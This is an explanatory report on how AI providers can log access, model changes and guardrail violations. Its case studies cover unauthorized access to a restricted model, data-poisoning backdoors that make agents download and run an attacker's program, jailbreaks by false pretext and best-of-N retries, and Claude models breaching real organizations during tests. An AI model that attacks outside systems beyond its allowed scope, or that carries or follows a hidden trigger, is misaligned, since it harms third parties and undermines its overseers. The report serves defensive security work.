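Anthropic confirmed much less than this. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. The company added that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from journalists, although it does not rule out an earlier internal alert. Citing Bloomberg, Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group still had access.

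Later coverage explained how the access may have happened but did less to confirm it. Tom's Hardware traced the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other attackers had compromised, and said that intruders had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. If so, a flaw in one company's software helped outsiders find another company's model two steps away. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, which summarises a report by the AFP news agency, adds that the vendor environment was separate from the systems for paying customers. That separation would limit the harm to customers, but alarms on the customer systems might not have covered the vendor environment.

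Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies had not got in too, if hobbyists could. The hobbyists' success shows that the route was open, but it is no evidence that spies used it. Anthropic could rule out other intruders only with a complete record of the vendor environment from 7 April onwards.

### What only the vendor could see

If the requests ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could record the time, the model, the credential and the prompts. These records might not look suspicious, because the credential belonged to someone with permission to evaluate models and a request for a simple website would not trigger a filter for hacking.

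An alert for the first use of a restricted model works whatever the prompt contains. Only about 50 organisations were on the list for Mythos, so staff could have checked each new user by hand. That check would catch a vendor with no right to use the model. But if the vendor was entitled to use it, a first request on launch day would look like an early start to its work, and staff would need to know which person had sent the request.

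The vendor was better placed to know that, because it could see whether the contractor logged in from a usual device, whether several people used the login at once, and whether the contractor had any assignment that involved Mythos. A provider that sees only the vendor's shared account cannot tell the contractor from other people using the contractor's login. Bloomberg reported that the permission came through a company for which the person had done evaluation work, so that company's assignment records may matter as well as the vendor environment's records.

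Wrong guesses would also have been useful evidence. Someone guessing a hidden model's name may request several models that do not exist, though a correct first guess would leave no failed requests. Depending on how the environment works, failed requests appear in the provider's log or only in the vendor's, and many systems discard them as typing errors.

### Evaluators and business software

An evaluator's environment can also give a model access to systems it should not reach. In July 2026 Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests in an environment run by the security company Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left a route open (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

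Neither company knew about the fault until additional monitoring exposed it, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of US Rep. Casar, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, which supports the criticism.

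Anthropic was able to reconstruct what had happened from the transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems. In four, a model attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity before Anthropic contacted them. The evidence had existed since April, but nobody had checked it for this problem. A log of outbound connections from the test machines would have been quicker to check, because any connection to an outside address is a fault in a test without internet access.

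Anthropic stopped its security evaluations on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. A supplier that has not heard about an incident may overwrite its logs, so the duty to give prompt notice should also apply to the provider.

The transcripts also helped Anthropic judge the cause. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Network connection records alone could not have supported that second judgement.

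Intruders can also get in through ordinary business software. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. The agents took less than 12 hours and exploited flaws in other companies' software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They read internal messages, some of which discussed advanced models, but did not reach model weights or source code, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 确认其内部系统遭访问*. The Mercor breach suggests how a model's name or location in such a message could help another intruder.

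This time Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. A provider in such a dispute needs the software suppliers' access logs, because its monitoring may have detected only part of the activity.

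### Logging terms for contracts

After an incident, a provider can demand a supplier's records only if the contract gives it that right, and the records may already be gone. The contract should therefore specify what the supplier records, who receives those records and how soon.

| Term | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every supplier: one login per person, with a current list of names, tasks and end dates | Ten people look like one account, and former workers keep their access |
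| Every supplier: entries that give the person, device, original network address, model, result and time in UTC | The provider sees only the supplier's own address and cannot match entries between companies |
| Every supplier: a live copy of the log for the provider | An intruder in the supplier's system can delete the only record |
| Cloud host: alerts for new keys, new permissions, newly enabled models and changed logging settings | An attacker can prepare an account and switch off its records before the spending rises |
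| Evaluator: a log of all outbound connections, and a test of the network barrier before each series of runs | A wrong setting can expose outside systems for months |
| Evaluator: full transcripts, with a named person responsible for reviewing them | The evidence exists, but nobody reads it |
| Both parties: notice of suspected misuse within a fixed number of hours, even if the extent is unknown | Each company waits for certainty while the access continues |
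| Both parties: a fixed storage period, and a stop on deletion when either one asks | Logs expire while lawyers discuss whether to share them |
| Subcontractors: the same terms | The trail ends at the first company in the chain |

The provider should test these terms before it needs them. For example, it can ask one of the supplier's employees to request a model she isn't entitled to use, without warning the people who watch the logs. It can then check how long the log entry takes to arrive and whether it identifies the employee or only a shared account.

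Some partners have good reasons to withhold part of the record. An independent evaluator may not want the developer to read its test questions, because the developer could train the next model on them. The provider can instead receive the names, times, models and network connections, while the evaluator keeps the prompts and answers for an agreed period. After an incident, someone both sides trust could read the relevant prompts and answers.

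Business customers may refuse to let the provider store their prompts, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine it with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). When a provider monitors prompts without storing them, it may have only the alarm left to examine. If someone steals such a customer's key, the customer will not have the thief's prompts either, because the thief sent them from elsewhere. The contract should therefore specify whether the provider may keep the text of a request that triggers an alarm, and for how long.

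## Recording changes to weights, training data and instructions

An intruder who gains access to a provider's systems may change a model instead of copying it, and an employee who skips a review can change one by accident. The service may keep answering at its usual speed and quality, so staff cannot rely on its performance to detect the change. They need a record of what should be running and a way to compare it with what is running.

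### What someone can change

A model's answers depend on its weights, its training data, and the instructions and software used with it. Someone with write access to the weight files can replace them, while someone who can add documents to the training data can teach the model behaviour its developers don't want, a technique called data poisoning. An attacker can also poison the data used in a fine-tuning job, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

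The other changes need no training. A sentence added to the system prompt affects the next answer. A safety filter that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 blocks fewer if somebody raises the threshold to 0.95. Altered serving code can add text to prompts or send some customers' requests to a different model.

Many of these changes have no effect on ordinary use. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so tests without the trigger will not detect it. A weakened safety filter may even reduce complaints, because it refuses fewer honest customers by mistake.

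### How a hash and a signature work

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A hash helps only if the value used for comparison is safe from tampering. An intruder who can replace both a weight file and its stored hash can make them match. A digital signature prevents this because creating one requires a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

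In RSA, one widely used method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. The signer turns a hash *h* into a signature

*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can then check that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *h*. Take *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. A hash of 2 gives the signature 29, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29. To check it, the verifier calculates 29³, or 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2. If an intruder alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 2 and the check fails. Anyone could work out *d* from numbers this small, but real keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits.

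### One checkpoint from training to loading

Suppose a training run ends with a checkpoint of 100 files, each holding 10 GB. The provider can protect it as follows.

1. The training job calculates a hash for each file as it writes it.
2. A program lists the names and hashes in a manifest. It includes the configuration and the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens.
3. A named person approves the release, and the signing system signs the manifest.
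4. The log records who signed which manifest and when.
5. Before loading the model, an inference server checks the signature, calculates every hash again and compares the results with the manifest. If a file differs, is missing or does not appear in the manifest, the server refuses to load the model and raises an alert.

The last step takes time because reading one terabyte at 2 GB per second takes more than eight minutes, and a provider whose servers restart often may be tempted to skip the check. The server can save time by hashing each file while loading it. This is also safer than hashing the files first and then reading them again to load them, because an intruder could replace a file between the two reads.

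*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for such manifests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025. One signature covers the whole list of hashes and sits in a separate file, so the provider does not have to repackage the model. OpenSSF considers signing especially important because different teams often train and deploy a model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it.

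The format works with ordinary keys and with Sigstore, an open-source signing system that Google (2025) recommends as the default for models. Sigstore can tie a signature to the signer's login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives example commands in which the person checking a model specifies whose signature to expect. Without that, a model an intruder signed under another name could pass the check.

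Sigstore also records each signing in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A provider that watches this log can notice signatures it did not make, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Entries in a public log could reveal when a developer finishes a new model, so a developer of unreleased models might prefer a private Sigstore installation, which the format allows.

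### What a mismatch and a match prove

A signature mismatch proves that the files differ from the signed ones, but not who changed them or why. The cause could be a failing disk, an interrupted download or an engineer compressing the model. Staff should keep the mismatched copy and compare it with a good one, because a few random errors look different from a systematic change to one layer. To avoid false alarms, the provider should sign each compressed version separately and record which signed version it was made from.

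A match proves that the files have not changed since somebody signed them. After a break-in, a host such as Hugging Face can use this to check that its public models are unaltered. But a model that someone poisoned before signing still passes. Maruseac and colleagues describe a model that passes as "untampered and authentic", although the check only rules out changes made after signing. A thief who steals the private key can also sign an altered model, which will pass until the provider withdraws the key.

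A match also doesn't show which model answered a particular customer. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not outputs or the origin of the training data. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing what a piece of software contains, can record a model's origins but, Sharif notes, offer no cryptographic proof. His draft proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to each answer, and he says no production system yet signs individual answers this way. For now, a provider can include its list of components and data sources in the signed manifest. This proves that nobody has altered the list since signing, but not that the list was accurate.

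ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on the UK government's voluntary code, requires developers to release hashes for any model components they share. It does not mention signatures, so a developer could comply by publishing hashes on a page that an intruder could also edit.

### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much poisoned data an attacker needs (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes,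 trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

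The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for the largest model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

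The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API.

However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

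Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Such paths might occur naturally on a company's machines, so the attacker would not need to deliver the trigger.

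With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the prompts with such a path. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and the poisoned models' benchmark scores were almost the same as a clean model's (58.5 against 58.3 per cent). A trigger made of rare characters worked on 10.5 per cent of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent, though this figure comes from a single training run.

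The two studies suggest that the number of documents an attack needs depends heavily on the behaviour. At the length Hu and colleagues used, 0.1 per cent of the data is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed.

Getting documents into a training set is also harder than posting them online. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated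 posting. Getting 500,000 documents in would take almost 400 million pages, and somebody would probably notice.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The agent backdoor became stronger with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. But when Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to make models favour one company over another, larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. Both teams tested models much smaller than today's leading ones.

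### What to log about training data

Staff are unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents by reading samples. If they read a million documents at random from a training set of a billion, they have a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. A provider is more likely to hear about an attack from outside, for example when a researcher reports a trigger, and must then check whether the documents are in its data.

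ETSI similarly warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its standard requires them to document where public data came from and recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's web address, and the time of collection. The time helps narrow a search, because a page collected in January cannot contain a comment posted in March.

The provider should keep an entry for each document, with its address, the time of collection and the versions of the software that extracted and filtered it. One entry per website would be too coarse, because a poisoned comment can sit on a reputable newspaper's page. At 300 bytes each, entries for a billion documents would fill 300 GB, less than the weights of a large model. The provider should also keep the collected text, because somebody may later delete the comment from the page, and staff cannot search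 a hash for a phrase.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. A search for the original wording could miss the rewritten version, so the record should link each rewritten document to its source.

The provider should also log which documents it used at each stage of training, so that it can find the last checkpoint from before the first poisoned document. This may not save much work, because if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average after 0.4 per cent of the training, and the provider has to repeat almost all of it. Undoing a poisoned fine-tuning job takes much less computation if the provider has kept the base model and the rest of the dataset.

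### The changes to Grok's instructions

Changes to a system prompt are quicker to make and undo than changes to weights. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because xAI let users see the prompt, but a colleague should have reviewed the change before it went live.

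In May, Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Somebody had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

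xAI did not say who had made the change, what the added text was or how it had got past the review. Even the time is ambiguous. The statement gives it in Pacific Standard Time, but California is on daylight time in May, so the change could have happened at 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. Anyone matching it to individual answers would need to know which.

A third failure, in July, shows the limits of publishing prompts. xAI said a software update had brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised. The programmer Simon Willison found that some of the text xAI blamed did not appear in its published prompt history, which staff updated by hand. He suggested updating the published copy automatically whenever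 a new prompt goes live. The company, now listed on GitHub as SpaceXAI, still has a public collection of Grok's prompts there.

A log of edits to the prompt file would probably have missed the July change, because that change came from other code. The provider should instead record a hash of the complete, assembled instructions that the model receives. An automatic check can compare this hash with the approved one every few minutes. The check would also catch a change like the one in May, even if the person who made it bypassed the review process and left no entry in its log.

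### The fields of a change record

ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a model works. Every entry should include the time in UTC and the reason for the change. The table lists the other fields.

| Change | Who made and approved it | What differed | Which requests it affected | How to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Person or program that wrote the files; release approver; signer | Old and new manifests; parent version; conversion software | Those answered by servers that loaded the new files | Reload the last good signed version and verify it |
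| Training data | Engineer or supplier; dataset reviewer | Documents added or removed, with source, time and text; filter version | Those answered by any model trained on that dataset version | Remove the documents and retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning job | Account that started it; person who accepted the result | Base model, dataset hash, settings, resulting weights | Those sent to the fine-tuned model | Return to the previous model, then repeat the job with clean data |
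| System prompt | Author; a different person as reviewer | Full text before and after; hash of the complete instructions | Those answered with the new text | Restore the old text and check the complete instructions |
| Safety filter | Author; safety reviewer | Rule or classifier version, threshold, exempted accounts | Those that passed but would have failed the old filter | Restore the old settings and rerun the old filter on stored requests |
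| Serving code | Author; reviewer; system that built the program | Changed lines, hash of the finished program, outside components | Those handled by the new program | Reinstall the old program and test it with the current prompt |

To fill in the fourth column, the provider can give each combination of weights, prompt, filter and code a release number and store that number with every request. Updates usually reach servers gradually, so the time of a change is not enough to establish which release handled a request. If a faulty prompt is on 5 per cent of servers for two hours, the provider can use the release number to identify the customers who received answers generated with that prompt. Without the number, the provider would have to treat everyone who used the service in those two hours as affected.

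The approval rule needs an exception for emergencies, or staff will bypass it. The rule could let one engineer make an urgent change alone, provided the system immediately alerts a second person and reverses the change if nobody approves it within an hour.

ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". After a break-in, the most recent backup may not qualify. If an intruder got in on 10 March and staff noticed on 20 March, a version saved on 15 March could contain the intruder's changes, even if it has a valid signature. Staff should restore a version from before 10 March, or compare the 15 March version with it line by line. They should also log the rollback as a change, since later requests will have a different release number.

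## Recording guardrail violations and choosing which to escalate

Most attempts to get round a model's safety measures fail, and investigators do not have time to read them all. A few reveal a method that anyone could reuse. The records must be detailed enough for staff to find those few among the failures.

### Where the records come from

The model itself is trained to refuse some requests. A refusal is text, so the log will record it as an ordinary answer unless software labels it. The label should allow for partial refusals, since a model may begin with a warning and then answer the question.

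Classifiers add a second source of records. An input classifier scores the prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The user may already have read part of the answer by then, so the log should give the number of tokens delivered rather than only whether the answer was stopped. Account-level review then covers many exchanges together and can reveal patterns that neither classifier would detect in a single exchange.

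Other records come from outsiders. Some report bypasses through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and others write in unprompted. Their reports are especially valuable because they can reveal bypasses that no classifier flagged. Staff should reproduce the bypass and then search stored prompts to see whether anyone else has used it.

Most bypasses change how a request looks while keeping its aim. A user may invent a harmless purpose, disguise the wording, divide a task into innocent-looking parts or try many variations. The log can describe the method in these broad terms, but access to the prompt itself needs to be restricted because anyone who reads it could use it.

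### Four grades of violation

A provider that reports "3,000 jailbreaks" could mean 3,000 failures or 3,000 harmful answers. Four grades make such a count easier to interpret.

| Grade | What happened | Fields that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | The user asked for something prohibited and got nothing useful | Policy category (the rule the request broke), classifier score and version, tokens delivered |
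| Single success | The model gave a useful harmful answer once | Prompt and answer, model version, reviewer's judgement |
| Repeatable bypass | The same prompt keeps working, perhaps for several accounts | Prompt fingerprint, successful and failed tries, accounts involved |
| Broad bypass | One method works across many harmful requests | Policy categories, results of tests on a fixed set of requests |

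A single success can be luck, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Attackers exploit this with best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. The log has to include failed attempts, or a prompt that worked once in 300 tries will look the same as one that worked the first time.

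Staff can test whether a bypass is repeatable by running the prompt 20 times in an isolated copy of the service, with the same model and classifier versions. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time will usually fail all 20 times, while one that works 60 per cent of the time will succeed about 12 times. Staff can then test how broad the bypass is by keeping the method but replacing the original question with 50 others from different policy categories.

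Staff also need a rule for what counts as a successful bypass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on defences against broad bypasses, uses a rubric that lists the topics a full answer would cover, and an answer has to cover a minimum number of them to count. The grader also considers whether the answer shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps, so a long answer containing only textbook generalities could fail.

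### A day of traffic in three stages

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day. Real guardrail violations are rare, so most automatic flags will be wrong, as most flags for extraction are.

| Stage | What goes in | What goes on to the next stage | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 10,000,000 exchanges | 100,000 flagged exchanges | For every exchange: time, account, versions, scores and tokens delivered. For flagged ones: the text as well |
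| Automated second review | 100,000 exchanges | 500 exchanges, grouped into 60 cases | The verdict on each exchange, the text of 3,000 likely violations and a random sample of 200 dismissed exchanges |
| Human review | 60 cases | 35 confirmed cases | The linked conversations, grade, reviewer's reasons and action taken. For false alarms: the scores and the reason for dismissal |

In the second stage, a larger model reads each flagged exchange along with the rest of the conversation. It dismisses 97,000 exchanges and finds 3,000 likely violations, of which the safeguards blocked 2,900. Of the blocked attempts, 2,500 are isolated, so the system counts them without involving a person. The other 400 come from accounts that kept trying or that used similar prompts. Human reviewers receive these 400 attempts and the 100 answers that were not blocked, grouped by account and prompt fingerprint.

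Reviewing 60 cases at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours, which is a day's work for two people. Reading all 3,000 likely violations at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or a day's work for about 31 people. The reviewers dismiss 25 cases, including one in which a toxicologist was preparing a lecture. The other 35 consist of 10 series of blocked attempts, 20 single successes, four repeatable bypasses and one broad bypass.

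The broad bypass should go to the incident team at once, even if only one account has used it, because the method could spread online within hours. The repeatable bypasses should go to the engineers who maintain the classifiers the same day. Single successes should be prioritised mainly by policy category, so instructions for growing a pathogen need urgent attention, while an abusive poem can wait. The series of blocked attempts may justify action against the accounts, but the safeguards worked in those cases.

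Staff can use the random sample to estimate how many violations the second review missed. If they find one real violation among the 200 dismissed exchanges in the sample, there may be about 485 among all 97,000. An estimate based on one violation is unreliable, so they should combine samples from several weeks. They should also sample exchanges that the first classifier never flagged.

### What developers have disclosed

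*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. It compares an earlier version with the one the paper recommends for production.

| Measure | Earlier two-stage system | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |

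The newer system needed about an eighth of the extra computing that the older one did, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at a rate about 42 per cent lower. It also refused more traffic. Refusals per 10 million requests would rise from 3,600 to 5,000 even if users behaved as before. Someone comparing the totals could mistake the increase for a rise in attacks, which is why each record needs to include the classifier version. The vulnerability rate depends partly on the testers' skill, so it is a poor guide to how often real attackers succeed.

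Numbers of banned accounts are harder to interpret. OpenAI's reported figure is thousands to tens of thousands of enforcement actions a week, which would reveal more about its safeguards if the company separated blocked attempts from successful bypasses. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, indexes a misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026 under 37 of the codes Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks. One code can cover many accounts, so that number is not comparable to a count of bans.

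### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later identified as espionage. It published the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

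Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm that was testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

Real security firms also ask models to scan networks and test passwords, with their clients' permission, so a classifier that scored each request separately could reasonably have allowed much of this work. Anthropic now cites state-sponsored espionage as a type of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. The four grades would not be enough here either, because an answer that helps someone scan a network is harmful only if the owner has not agreed to the scan.

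To recognise such a campaign, staff need records that link accounts, sessions, the commands the model ran, the systems it targeted and the purpose the user gave. A list of 30 targets in unrelated industries would be a good reason to ask for proof of permission, but it would not show that the user lacks permission, because a large testing firm may have 30 clients.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also added classifiers and updated its detection systems to recognise similar patterns. To notify the victims, Anthropic had to know whom the model had attacked, which it could not have learned from a classifier score alone.

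### How long providers keep prompts

Reviewers can read a conversation only while the provider keeps it, and under a zero-retention contract the provider does not store it. The main providers' retention terms in 2026 differ considerably, and most have exceptions.

| Service | Usual rule for prompts and answers | Exceptions and review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, which may include classifier outputs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
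| OpenAI API, zero retention | No customer content in abuse logs | Keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice |
| Anthropic API, zero retention | Nothing stored after the answer | Keeps classifier results; may keep flagged content for up to two years |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | 30 days | Keeps flagged content longer; zero retention only with express permission |
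| Google Cloud, most Google models | May log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Mythos, Fable and newer OpenAI models | Up to 30 days for everything | The model's developer can approve an exemption |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff may review flagged content |
| Microsoft's Azure service | May store a sample after signs of abuse | Approved customers can switch off storage and human review, but automated review may continue |

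These rules come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google Cloud, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Microsoft. A separate Anthropic notice describes its practice of keeping classifier results under zero retention. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to keep flagged chats for up to two years and their scores for up to seven. Laws may require companies to keep some records even longer.

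The exceptions for flagged content have a serious gap, because the classifier often does not recognise a successful bypass. The exchange then goes unflagged, and the provider deletes it on schedule. If a researcher reported a bypass 45 days after its first use, the Gemini API's 55-day store would still contain that use, but a 30-day store would not. Under zero retention, the provider could not search for earlier uses.

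Logging scores without the text also makes the four grades harder to assign. Staff can still count blocked requests, but they cannot read a delivered answer to decide whether it was harmful, or rerun the prompt. A fingerprint of each prompt would at least show whether many accounts sent something similar. Google Cloud's terms for one cyber-focused version of Gemini allow this kind of technique, using anonymised "shingles" (short overlapping pieces of text).

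### The dispute over zero retention

Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. It argued that software has to compare prompts over time to detect best-of-N attacks, espionage and extortion. In a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could "pose real risks to our business success". It later argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that monitoring can also protect business customers, because some misuse involves credentials stolen from them.

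OpenAI agreed that some risks appear only across several interactions but disputed that the provider has to store the text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it argued that compulsory storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. Anthropic heard similar objections. Banks and law firms have rules about who may read confidential material, and adding a company that stores data can mean notifying every client and changing contracts. The theft of Notion's transcripts from Fireworks AI supports these concerns, since text that a provider does not store cannot be stolen from it.

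Access controls reduce but do not remove the risk of storing conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and look up individual requests by number. These measures protect customers mainly from curious employees, and less from an intruder who takes over the storage system.

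The two companies' designs have since become much more alike. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, lets automated systems look for patterns in text that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic began an early rollout of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud storage, with their own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software scans the stored text periodically and alerts both Anthropic and the customer. Only the customer can read the text that triggered the alert.

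In September, Anthropic weakened its case for 30-day retention, which it had called "essential", by offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. It may have judged those customers to be low-risk, but it accepted a gap in the records that it had argued against.

When customers hold the logs, they have to provide staff to investigate the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank will want to investigate if someone steals its key, but a customer that is misusing the model has no such incentive, and it controls the evidence. If the software examines each customer's store separately, an attacker with keys from three companies will leave only part of the pattern in each store.

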